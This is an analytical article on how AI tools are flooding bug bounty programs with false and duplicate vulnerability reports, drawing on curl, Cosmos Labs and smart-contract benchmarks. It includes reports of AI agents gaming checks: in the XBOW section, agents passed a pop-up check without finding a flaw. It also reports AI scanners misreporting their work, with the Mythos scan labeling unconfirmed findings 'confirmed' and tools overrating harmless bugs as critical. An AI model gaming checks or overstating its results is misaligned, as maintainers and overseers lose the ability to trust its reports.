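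Thirty minutes per report is a reasonable guess if most reports are easy to dismiss. If a reviewer can reject 80% of them in 10 minutes, and the other 20% take two hours because someone has to start a test network and run the attack, the average is 32 minutes. If AI makes the bogus reports more convincing and 40% need two hours, the average rises to 54 minutes. Cosmos Labs would then need 18 to 45 hours a day to review the same number of reports.

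Serious findings may take far longer to validate. Security leaders surveyed for HackerOne's 2026 report said a critical one takes 30 hours on average, although HackerOne doesn't specify whether that means working time or time spent waiting. Lee found that public programs felt the surge more than private ones, and that those with open-source repositories had even higher submission rates. Cosmos Labs' software is open source, which may partly explain why its increase was so much larger than HackerOne's.

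As acceptance rates fall, programs spend more triage time for each useful report. If each submission took 30 minutes to review, Wordfence would have spent about 1.7 hours on triage for every report it accepted in October and 3.6 hours in April. A program that pays thousands of dollars for a valid report can easily afford that, but it's harder to find experienced engineers to review the submissions, since they are often the same people who have to write the fixes.

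## Why do AI tools report flaws that are not there?

A language model searching for flaws picks out code that resembles code people have described as flawed, then writes an account of how an attack on it would work. When the account is wrong, it often leaves out something elsewhere that blocks the attack, such as a check in another file or a rule about who can send which message. The write-up is equally fluent whether or not the flaw is real. Real flaws are rare in code that many people have already searched, so even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms there.

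### The kinds of false finding

The crudest error is to describe a function that the software doesn't have, which a text search can reveal in seconds. It takes longer to rule out a claim that misdescribes how real code behaves. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), investigated a claim that an attacker could drain deposits from a payment contract by pushing a subtraction below zero. The attack works only if the result wraps around to a huge number, as it did in the Cosmos EVM theft, but this contract uses a version of the programming language Solidity that cancels the transaction instead. Whether an arithmetic slip is harmless or a multimillion-dollar flaw can therefore depend on the language version declared at the top of a file.

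Other reports show that an attacker can reach suspicious code, but not that doing so causes harm. OpenZeppelin also rejected a claim that a trader could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. The trader can call the cancel function twice, but the second call fails because the first erases the trader's address from the order, and the function rejects orders without an address. Both claims were in the answer key of a test for AI agents, and OpenZeppelin doesn't say whether a person or an AI first made them. The claims illustrate these errors but don't show how often AI makes them.

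Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) sets out the rules for a contest on Firedancer, a program for running validators on the Solana blockchain. A report doesn't qualify if it shows that code is reachable without showing that it's exploitable. The rules also exclude some differences between Firedancer and Agave, another Solana validator program. Researchers can feed both programs the same input and compare the results. If the programs return different error codes, the testing tool crashes, but the finding is ineligible because no validator would crash and the two programs would still agree on the ledger.

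Some attacks work only from a state the network can never be in. In its guidance for AI agents that help with bounty reports, the Ethereum Foundation tells them to reject reports of such attacks, and gives an empty validator set and unrealistic balances as examples. An agent might correctly notice that a program divides a reward by the number of validators and would crash if there were none, but a network without validators has already stopped. For bugs in how the ledger changes, the foundation requires researchers to start from a state derived from the live network.

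An attack can also depend on powers that the attacker isn't supposed to have. Immunefi excludes attacks that need leaked keys, privileged accounts or control of most of the network. Firedancer contestants must specify the attacker's position, such as a validator with tokens at stake, and which inputs the attacker controls. Firedancer divides its work among isolated components called tiles, and its contest excludes attacks that begin with a tile already under the attacker's control.

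AI agents make this mistake with smart contracts too. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on a contract that had lost tokens because one of its functions didn't check who was calling it. The model GLM-5 never mentioned that function. Its warnings included one about price limits that the contract's owner controls, which are normally dangerous only if the owner is dishonest or loses the keys.

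AI tools also describe harmless bugs as critical. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) had versions of Claude Opus and Codex examine OpenVM, software that mathematically proves that a program ran correctly. The models made only valid observations about the code and rated several of them critical or high severity, but none was exploitable.

Sometimes even a working attack doesn't matter much. Shastry's *Trust No Single Witness* describes a confirmed attack in which one computer on the Ethereum network could disrupt another. The Ethereum Foundation rejected the report as out of scope because the attacker had to use about as many resources as the victim. A test that shows only the disruption doesn't measure the resources each side uses.

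### False alarms when flaws are rare

Even an AI tool that most people would call accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool checks 1,000 places in a protocol's code, two of which contain real flaws. If it catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound code, it raises on average 1.8 true alarms and 49.9 false ones, so under 4% of its alarms are right.

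Catching every real flaw would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the 998 places without flaws. For half of the alarms to be right, the tool would have to flag less than 0.2% of them. The table below shows how the result changes if the code has more flaws, or if someone tests each alarm by running an attack, assuming the tests confirm 90% of the real flaws.

| Illustrative case | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
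|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in 1,000 places | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Twenty flaws in 1,000 places | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two flaws, and a realistic test that 1% of false alarms pass | 1.6 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Two flaws, and an unrealistic test that 20% of false alarms pass | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, makes the same argument with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of having it.

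Flaws that AI can find seem to be rare in deployed contracts. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two new ones, or about one for every 1,400 contracts, though they may have missed others. Early models could also report mostly false flaws in contracts that had real ones. *The Deception Delta* (2026) cites a test of GPT-4 and Claude on 52 contracts that attackers had already exploited. The models identified roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% of the flaws they reported were real.

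### What running the attack proves

Requiring a proof of concept removes many false alarms because a persuasive write-up has no effect on whether the code runs. When the Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team ran groups of AI agents on Ethereum's protocol code, its main rule was that nothing counts as a finding until someone who didn't write the attack can run it against the real code. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the team divides the work. Some agents turn a part of the code into a testable claim, which names a property that must hold and a way it might break. Others trace the code and try to break it. A third group checks each candidate independently and removes duplicates, and a person makes the final decision.

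The agents found real bugs, including one that let an attacker remotely crash gossipsub, part of the messaging layer that Ethereum's validators rely on. But most candidate bugs were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and the team spent far more effort judging them than finding them. In mature, heavily audited code, almost no candidates passed review. Baxevanis did not publish counts, arguing that they would reflect the code more than the method, so nobody can compare the team's false-alarm rate with the illustrative one above.

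The team kept seeing three kinds of test that passed for the wrong reason:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version for developers with extra checks. In the version people actually run, the number wraps around and nothing crashes.
- The test builds an internal value by hand and passes it straight to a function. An attacker could never get that value there, because earlier code rejects it.
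- A formal proof succeeds, but the statement it proves is trivially true or weaker than the agent intended.

The Ethereum Foundation's bounty program, like that of Cosmos Labs, won't accept a unit test alone, because such a test can't capture interactions between nodes or the protocol's defenses. Researchers must show the attack from the point of view of a running node, usually on a small private network.

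A test can also stop too early. OpenZeppelin examined a proof of concept for an attack on a pool of tokens, in which the attacker withdraws again before the first withdrawal has finished. The proof of concept relied on the attacker's balance midway through, which the contract had not yet reduced, to show that the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. But each withdrawal eventually subtracts its own amount, and if the total exceeds what the attacker owns, a subtraction fails and the blockchain undoes all the withdrawals. The test should have checked how much money the attacker had at the end.

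### Checking without a language model

For most attacks, XBOW, which sells AI agents that test software by attacking it, doesn't let a language model judge whether the attack worked. Dolan-Gavitt, who works there, describes hiding a long random string somewhere outsiders shouldn't be able to read, such as a file on a server. If the agent returns the string, it must have gained access, and a few lines of ordinary code can check that the strings match.

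XBOW can't plant strings in systems it doesn't control, so in those systems it asks the agent for other evidence that ordinary code can check. For example, to prove that it can run commands in a database, the agent supplies one web request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. XBOW then sends both requests itself and times the replies.

Agents that can run commands still need such a check. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent appeared to have read a server's password file, but because of a mistake with quotation marks it had read the file on its own machine. Agents also found ways to pass XBOW's checks without finding a flaw. One check looked for a pop-up message as evidence that an attacker could run code on a website. XBOW had forgotten to restrict the type of web address, so an agent submitted an address that was itself a command to show the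 pop-up.

XBOW has had some success outside its own tests. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that XBOW's tool reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. But the phrase "zero false positives" in the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk is too strong, even by the talk's own account. Some home storage software deliberately lets users read any file, so an agent can retrieve the hidden string without exploiting anything.

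Business-logic flaws, where the software works as written but its rules allow something they shouldn't, are also hard to check automatically. In *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, Ciccone (2026) writes that XBOW still checks most findings with fixed tests, but compares complex business-logic findings with a generated description of the threats, which leaves more room for error.

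XBOW's approach works well for cryptocurrency theft because an ordinary program can replay the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and check whether the attacker ended up richer. This works even for many business-logic flaws, provided the attacker can profit from them within the test.

### How good are agents at finding smart contract flaws?

In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a three-part test of AI agents on smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 known flaws from 40 audits, but launch coverage and later research give 120. In the first part, the agent lists the flaws it finds in the code, and a language model compares the list with the answer key. In the second, the agent has to repair the code without breaking it. In the third, it has to steal funds on a private blockchain, and ordinary code checks whether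 it succeeded.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports the developers' own results, in which the best scores at launch were 45.6% for finding flaws, 41.5% for repairing them and 72% for exploiting them. Peng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, re-ran the finding and exploiting parts and added 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The newest comparable results are in Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026). Mansouri's employer, Dedaub, sells audits and tested the agents on code its own staff had audited.

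| Test | Flaws found by the best agent | Exploit score of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at launch, February 2026 | 45.6% | 72%, now given as 71.0% |
| EVMbench, re-run by Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| 22 real attacks, Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 65% | 0% |
| Six Solidity audits, Mansouri, June 2026 | 40% | Not tested |
| Six Solidity audits, Mansouri, autumn 2026 | 60% | Not tested |

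The rows come from tests on different code, so they don't form a single trend. Dedaub had also re-run its highest-scoring agent on only four of the six audits. But the gain between June and autumn is large, and Mansouri attributes most of the improvement in plain models to the models themselves. The zero for real attacks comes from agents from February that had six hours per attack, so it doesn't establish a limit on today's models.

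None of the EVMbench scores for finding flaws counts false alarms, so an agent that listed every function in the code could score very well. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no reliable way to tell whether a reported flaw outside the answer key is a false alarm or something the human auditors missed. OpenZeppelin reviewed part of the answer key and found at least four "high severity" flaws that can't be exploited, including the double refund and the subtraction below zero. An agent that correctly leaves these out scores lower than one that reports them.

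Mansouri found that an average of 4.5 of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit were bugs that Dedaub's auditors had already identified, and about 1.1 were serious bugs the auditors had missed. The agents rated the rest as minor or informational.

More than half of those findings were therefore real, compared with under 4% in the base-rate example. But these were only the agents' top ten, and the code had many serious bugs to find (61 across eight projects). Code in a bounty program has often been audited already, and other researchers have searched it since, so the same agent will probably be wrong much more often there. The Ethereum Foundation's experience with heavily audited code suggests this too.

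### Why different people send the same report

The duplicates Lee described at HackerOne arise because some flaws are easy for almost every model to spot and others are hard for all of them. Researchers who use AI on the same code therefore find the same flaws more often than they would by searching at random.

The results from Peng and colleagues show how strong this effect is. They ran eight agents on the 22 real attacks, and each found about half of the flaws on average. All eight missed the same four flaws. If each agent's successes were random, the chance of all eight missing a particular flaw would be about 0.4%, so they probably wouldn't all miss any of the 22. All or nearly all of the agents found another six. Four of the eight agents were the same model at different settings, which increases the overlap, but researchers in a bounty program often share a model too.

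Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who use the same models share the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, whose business depends on human researchers, but the four flaws that every agent missed support the argument.

Linux kernel developers see the same overlap. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He said most of the recent reports were correct, but duplicates now came in every day. In May, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted new kernel documentation warning that researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day.

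These duplicates are a security problem as well as a nuisance. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) argues that developers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, since a criminal may have found it with the same model and told nobody.

The same false findings can recur. Baxevanis found that the agents kept rediscovering and reporting issues the team had already fixed or rejected unless they had a list of those issues. A bounty program faces the same problem with many separate senders, who usually can't see which claims the program has already rejected.

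### Limits of the models and careless use

Some false findings come from limits that a better prompt won't remove. Chaliasos and Pham gave their models instructions written by security experts and still got no exploitable findings on OpenVM. They suspect that the software was too interconnected for a model that can read only a limited amount at once. An agent can divide the code among copies of itself, but two modules that are each secure can be unsafe together, so each copy has to report what its module assumes about the others. A short summary may leave out an important detail, while a long one fills up the main agent's memory. Cloudflare, which runs AI agents on its own code, likewise found that general coding agents can hold only a small part of a large codebase and lose information when they compress it.

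AI tools also report false flaws because they misjudge what code does. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms and attributed 63% to misclassifying a point in the program, for instance by treating a harmless operation as dangerous, and 15% to lost context between functions. Some of the models were old, but in detectors where the model itself judged the code, switching to a stronger one reduced the share of errors from misread context and increased the share from misclassification. A model that can read more code may therefore still raise false alarms about it.

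Whether a false finding becomes a bogus report depends on the user. Chaliasos and Pham checked the "critical" findings from the plain models and discarded them. They then ran their company's AI auditor for more than nine hours. It returned many findings, and after a quick manual check they picked out a flaw that would let a false mathematical proof pass as true. OpenVM's developers agreed that it was critical and fixed it. Someone who had pasted the models' first answers into a bounty form would have sent several false alarms marked critical and missed the real flaw.

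The security firm Trail of Bits went much further in its review of Miden, another system for proving that programs ran correctly. Dahlgren (2026) explains in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that the firm's agents spent six months building analysis tools and a mathematical model of the software. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds.

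Few bounty hunters can spend six months on preparation, but ruling out the most common errors takes much less work. A researcher can run the attack on the release version, start from a realistic state and use only the access an outsider would have. *OpenAnt* (2026) automates similar steps and reports substantially fewer false positives. It first tests each claim against what a realistic attacker could do, then runs the attack in an isolated environment. Hunters who skip these checks save hours, and where submitting is free, the program bears most of the burden of a wrong report.

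## Are AI-assisted reports getting better?

AI-assisted reports to curl are clearly getting better. curl is a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Gülen's crypto story cited it as a victim of AI slop. The story was right about why curl had stopped paying for reports, but its picture of the reports curl was receiving was out of date. On the day it appeared, 22 April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, declared the slop problem over in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them AI-assisted, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024.

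curl isn't a crypto project, but it has better public records than any crypto program. Its policy is to publish every report once the team has dealt with it, including the wrong ones, so outsiders can check Stenberg's account. Stenberg does have a financial interest, because he sells support contracts for curl and overloaded maintainers are a good argument for buying one. But a flood of junk supports that argument as well as a flood of real flaws does, so it doesn't explain why his account changed.

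### curl's record

curl opened its bounty in 2019. By July 2025 the program had turned up 81 real flaws for a little over $90,000, or about $1,100 each. By then it was going badly. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) gives a rate of about two reports a week that year, of which some 5% were genuine and 20% were "AI slop", his term for careless machine-written reports. He suspected AI in many of the others too. Each report occupied three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours each. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours on reports for every real flaw it learned about.

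Many of the bogus reports were about strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking that it fits. AI models report the call as an overflow even though curl's code has already checked the length. Around the end of 2025, the project banned strcpy from its code. Stenberg expected no net gain, because chatbots would produce bogus reports about something else.

Other people were getting good results from AI at the same time. ZeroPath and Aisle, two companies with AI tools for finding flaws, sent curl a list of 809 possible problems. According to the 17 October 2025 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's email newsletter, about 15% were real, and the team fixed them. By 13 December, three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, all found by AI tools. A week later, Stenberg counted twelve new reports on HackerOne, none of them valid, though good ones also arrived,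 some by email. curl was still paying rewards at this point, so the good and bad reports came in under the same rules.

On 1 February 2026 curl ended its rewards and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg's newsletter of 12 February noted that fewer reports were coming in, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub was a poor fit, partly because it had no way to publish invalid reports or label the AI-written ones. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and wondered whether the move would let the careless senders back in.

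Mostly it didn't, but a great many other reports arrived. On 18 April curl was getting one every 20 hours.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Rewards | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Yes | HackerOne |
| February 2026 | Fewer than before | Not published | No | GitHub |
| April 2026 | About 8 a week | 15–16% | No | HackerOne |

A rate of 15–16% still means that about five in six reports don't describe a vulnerability. Stenberg later said that about 43% of reports for most of 2026 described an ordinary bug, which leaves roughly 40% that described neither, or more than three a week at April's pace. Some of these will be duplicates or complaints about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. But curl probably gets more useless reports now than it did in the first half of 2025, when it got two reports a week in total.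 The useless reports are much less stupid than they were, and curl also gets many more useful ones.

The improvement has lasted. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the same weeks that slop had been practically gone since the spring. The curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, as many as in the bounty's first six years, against nine published in all of 2025. Some of the 81 came from reporters the project already knew. Aisle, which works closely with the project, accounts for 35 published vulnerabilities over roughly the past year.

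Nearly all of these flaws are minor. The main exception came on 15 September, when a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, which checks open-source software, to find a flaw that curl rated high severity. A malicious server could in principle take control of a program that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely, because the attack needs an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory. Before this, curl had last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023.

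### Better models, no money or a different platform?

Within about a month, curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reports to GitHub and back, and AI companies released the more capable models that Lee linked to HackerOne's surge.

The platform is the weakest explanation for the improvement, because plenty of slop came through HackerOne up to January and hardly any from March. The platform could still have contributed if HackerOne tightened its filters in between, or if the month on GitHub made some careless senders stop for good.

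Ending the rewards explains the drop in junk reports better than it explains the rise in good ones. People who guess for money have no reason to guess for free. In July 2025, Stenberg doubted that ending the rewards would stop the bad reports, because many careless senders seemed to believe they were helping. The slop that arrived in February proved him partly right. He also expected to lose some skilled professionals, but curl got more good reports than ever after it stopped paying for them.

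Better models can explain that and also part of the drop in slop, since someone who submits a model's answer without reading it will still send a correct report if the answer is correct. Stenberg says proofs of concept used to be a really complicated part of a researcher's work and now take "a prompt or two", so a model can run an attack and drop it if it fails.

In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were also getting more and better reports. People from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers with nothing to complain about were less likely to answer. Still, it's unlikely that so many projects changed their rewards or their platform in the same few months.

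The best test of the models comes from scans that companies ran on curl's code and sent directly to the team, because neither the hope of a bounty nor the platform influenced the results.

| Scan | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, October 2025 | 809 | Not given | About 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trail of Bits, probably with OpenAI's models, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | All but a few |
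| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 41 |

The share of findings that pointed to a real problem rose from about 15% in the first scan to 91% in the last. By then the team had fixed hundreds of the easier bugs, which should have made accuracy harder to achieve. The companies may just have become stricter about what they send. Stenberg suspected this of the Mythos scan, which also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms. But stricter filtering would also be an improvement, since it requires the sender to tell good findings from bad ones.

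The tools are still poor at judging whether a problem matters. Anthropic's scanner presented all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed about five. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as low severity, so it might have accepted a few more in the spring. One of the 45 findings proposed replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw that the finding warned about. The Mythos scan had labeled its five findings "confirmed", although nobody at curl had confirmed them, and three turned out to be limitations that curl already documents.

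Curl didn't keep paying for reports on HackerOne while the new models came out, so its results alone can't show how much the money mattered. Wordfence kept paying and raised its rewards. Its combined figure for accepted and duplicate reports, a rough measure of how many were correct, barely changed between October and April, while curl's rate of confirmed flaws rose from about 5% in mid-2025 to about 15%. This suggests that removing the money helped curl, but the evidence is weak because WordPress plugins attract different researchers and have different flaws. The new models probably account for most of the increase in good reports at curl, and the end of the rewards probably accounts for some of the drop in bad ones.

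Crypto programs may not see the same result from better models alone. Their top rewards are far higher than curl's were, so people who submit careless reports have more reason to keep trying.

### Evidence from outside curl

Plunkett's remark that valid reports to Cosmos had also risen fits curl's experience, but he gave no numbers and had reason to defend the program. Immunefi's 18% rise in confirmed and paid reports in July is stronger evidence, because a program has to agree to pay. HackerOne's chief executive told Zorz that payouts to researchers grew even faster in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Both companies sell bounty services, so they benefit when bounties appear to work.

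Google has looked at how serious AI-discovered flaws are. Its threat intelligence group examined vulnerabilities published between January 2025 and August 2026 and picked out those that AI had probably found. Half of these allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run their own programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, also gives Google's risk ratings:

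| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Anything higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

AI found more medium-risk flaws and fewer low-risk ones, with no visible difference in the highest-risk flaws. Google's researchers think this largely reflects what people use the tools on, since research programs use AI agents to examine infrastructure and sensitive security boundaries. curl, where anyone can use a model to look for flaws anywhere, gets mostly trivial findings.

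The data also can't show whether reports are getting more accurate, because a bogus report never becomes a published vulnerability. A tool could send a hundred false claims for every real one, and these figures would count only the real one. Google sells AI models and security services, so it has an interest in the headline finding, although its own researchers raised the main caveat.

Bogus reports appear to persist outside curl. Wordfence's rejections are rising, and the Ethereum Foundation's own agents produced many wrong candidates. These results are compatible with curl's because the best AI-assisted reports have become much better, while programs differ in how many weaker ones they receive.

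### From rejecting reports to fixing flaws

A bogus report needs no more work once somebody has shown that it's wrong, but the team still has most of its work to do on a valid one. Stenberg's *The pressure* (late May 2026) lists the steps: check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find which version introduced the flaw, write a public advisory, and discuss all of it with the researcher and the rest of the team.

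When the share of valid reports also rises, the work of fixing vulnerabilities grows much faster than the number of reports. Two reports a week, with 5% valid, yield one real vulnerability every ten weeks. Eight a week, with 15% valid, yield 1.2 every week. Reports have quadrupled, but there are twelve times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

In April Stenberg wrote that very few of the people who send reports ever contribute a fix. Many of the findings from Anthropic's scanner came with a suggested patch, and a few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the scan.

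By early June, Stenberg was apologizing to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes to curl. The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers went back to working on features and documentation, and no emergency came up. The relief was temporary, however, and curl's mid-October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, a new record.

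Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix ships. He limits public reporting to flaws that wouldn't do terrible damage, and hopes more people will share the work.

A crypto project can't safely copy this for any flaw that lets someone steal tokens, because a thief could exploit the flaw the same day. Even ordinary disclosure leaves little time. Markovic describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent found and that attackers were exploiting within four days of its publication. In the Cosmos EVM case, attackers took about 20 hours.

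Crypto fixes also need more people to act on them. If Cosmos Labs gets 90 valid reports a month, the more hopeful of the two cases suggested earlier, it has to write as many as 90 patches a month in private, and every affected chain then has to test and install them.

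## Do real flaws get missed in the flood?

Programs do mishandle reports of real flaws, but the Cosmos program made its costliest mistake on a report its engineers had read and tested. Cosmos Labs learned of the Cosmos EVM flaw nearly four months before thieves used it in August 2026. The engineers wrote a fix but misjudged which chains were in danger.

A real report can fail at three points, and a flood could contribute at each of them:

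| What goes wrong | How a flood could cause it | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the report | It waits in a long queue, or a limit on submissions keeps it out | A macOS flaw, for a time |
| Someone reads it and wrongly rejects it | Reviewers have less time and expect most reports to be wrong | Park's CometBFT bug |
| The program accepts it but underrates the danger | Testers give up after fewer attempts | Cosmos EVM |

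Hiring more people to read reports would help with long queues. It wouldn't necessarily have helped with Cosmos EVM.

### The report of 25 April

On 25 April, four days after Plunkett's post about the surge in reports, a researcher used the bounty program to report the arithmetic error in Cosmos EVM that let an account's balance fall below zero and wrap round. Cosmos Labs' testers tried the attack on networks whose tokens have 18 decimal places, as ether does. All the live Cosmos EVM chains the company knew of were set up that way. The attack failed in the tests, and the company "incorrectly concluded that it affected only non-18-decimal networks", according to its post-mortem, quoted by The Hacker News.

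A failed reproduction is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the testers initially saw an even chance that ordinary chains were at risk, and would reproduce a real attack four times out of five. After one failure, the chance that ordinary chains are at risk is still one in six. If the testers were rushed and would succeed only half the time, that chance is one in three. Both figures are too high to treat the fix as routine when millions of dollars could be lost.

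Cosmos Labs did fix the code. Rekt's *Mantra* (2026), an anonymous account of the thefts, traces the fix to a change proposed on 13 May and publicly described as guarding balance subtraction against underflow (going below zero). The company merged it on 15 May, but only into the main branch, where developers prepare future versions. Chains run numbered releases, which didn't include the fix until August, so anyone could read it for three months while the live chains didn't have it.

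According to The Block, other researchers exposed the mistake in early August, when their independent reports established that the flaw affected every Cosmos EVM chain. The team had confirmed this by 13 August. Most programs' rules would treat those reports as duplicates, but they were the most valuable ones Cosmos Labs received about this flaw because they contained the evidence that its own tests had missed. A program that closes duplicates of a low-rated report without comparing the evidence can leave a wrong rating in place.

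Rekt adds that a researcher had published a full description of the attack on 27 July, reportedly after sending it to the program through HackerOne. If that's right, the method was public for 24 days before the first theft. The other accounts don't mention the publication, so this is much less certain than the rest of the timeline.

### Why the fix went out in public

A silent patch relies on attackers not noticing which of many code changes closes a security hole. Cosmos Labs' policy at the time was to explain low- and medium-severity flaws about four weeks after releasing the fix, and high-severity flaws only when the affected version reached end of life, typically after a year. If a flaw posed an immediate or network-wide risk, the company promised to take emergency measures, distribute the fix privately or coordinate an upgrade before disclosing anything.

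By 13 August the flaw clearly posed such a risk, yet Cosmos Labs kept to the silent process. It reasoned that the fix had been public on the main branch since May and that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw. But three months without known exploitation offered little reassurance once a new release was about to draw attention to the change. That the fix was already public was also a reason to warn the chains privately, because a warning would have told them what attackers could already find out.

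The company used its private channel that same week for a different critical flaw in the same software. Carrera, whose firm develops the XRPL EVM sidechain, received a private notice of that flaw on 12 August, along with a temporary defence. Within 48 hours the developers put the defence to a vote. All 16 validators who voted supported it, and it passed on 15 August, blocking the known attack before any patch was public. Nobody sent the chains a similar notice about the flaw from April.

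| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August, 23:01 | Cosmos Labs publishes releases containing the fix |
| 20 August, 07:16 | A developer at Push Chain publicly describes the flaw and how to exploit it |
| 20 August, 19:06 | First theft, from MANTRA |
| 21 August, 03:36 | Cosmos Labs emails chains privately and recommends upgrading |
| 22 August, 19:46 | Theft from TAC; KiiChain loses tokens the same evening |
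| 22 August, 23:45 | Cosmos Labs advises all unpatched chains to halt |
| 24 August | Cosmos Labs publicly acknowledges the incident |

Cosmos Labs said in its post-mortem, as reported by The Block, that it had disguised the fix in the August releases to make it harder to work out. This can't have achieved much, because an undisguised version of the fix had been public since May. The release notes mentioned "important" security fixes without identifying the flaw.

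The secrecy also kept useful information from defenders. The Push Chain developer credited the discovery to an audit by the security firm Hacken and wrote that no release contained the fix, although two releases with the fix had come out eight hours earlier. The developer might have waited to publish if they had known about those releases. A developer working on ZetaChain found that copying the fix into that chain's modified version of the software left the vulnerable code running, because the modified version contained a second copy of that code. Teams that don't know what a patch is for can easily miss a second copy.

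Cosmos Labs called it "highly unusual" for a developer to publish an exact attack path and said this can make an attack more likely. The Push Chain post probably did help, but MANTRA found that someone had funded the attacker's wallet almost four hours before it appeared. If that money was meant for this attack, the thief was preparing within about four and a half hours of the release, and may have learned of the flaw from the release itself or from something earlier. MANTRA gives the times without drawing a conclusion.

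### The thefts

MANTRA lost 600 million tokens from its burn address, where people send tokens to destroy them, and another 121 million from a dormant wallet. Its monitoring didn't cover the burn address because the developers assumed nothing could leave it. The attack also took from one account what it added to another, so the total supply changed by only one base unit, the smallest amount the ledger can record. Nobody noticed the first theft for nearly four hours. MANTRA says no users lost funds, but tokens that holders had thought destroyed could be sold, and the price fell 18.5% around the time the chain halted.

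On TAC, the attacker took almost three billion tokens from the staking pool, which holds validators' deposits, and sold 1.2 billion of them for about $950,000. Nesa is probably another of the six chains, though Cosmos Labs hasn't named it. The analytics firm Bubblemaps estimated that the Nesa thief moved tokens with a face value of $50 million but made only $60,000 because there were so few buyers. Bubblemaps also suspected a different attacker, since the funding and methods didn't match those of the earlier thefts.

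BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) estimates the loss at around $14.8 million, based on the value of the tokens taken from MANTRA, TAC and KiiChain. The $5.7 million in sales across all six chains is closer to what the thieves earned, though Cosmos Labs estimated half of that figure from exchange volumes and the affected chains supplied the other half.

### The complaints and the answers

MANTRA's main complaint was that twenty hours "was not a realistic window" for its validators to assess, build, test and coordinate an upgrade, especially without an advisory naming the flaw. It has asked the Cosmos maintainers for clearer disclosure and agreed deadlines for adding security fixes to the releases that chains run.

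KiiChain objected that it had no advance notice, that the release wasn't marked as critical, and that Cosmos Labs didn't tell affected chains about it until 21 August. Harrison quotes KiiChain calling the loss "avoidable" and notes that Cosmos Labs' official X account had carried no warning about the release. KiiChain's most useful argument was that a patch takes days to roll out, whereas "a halt takes minutes".

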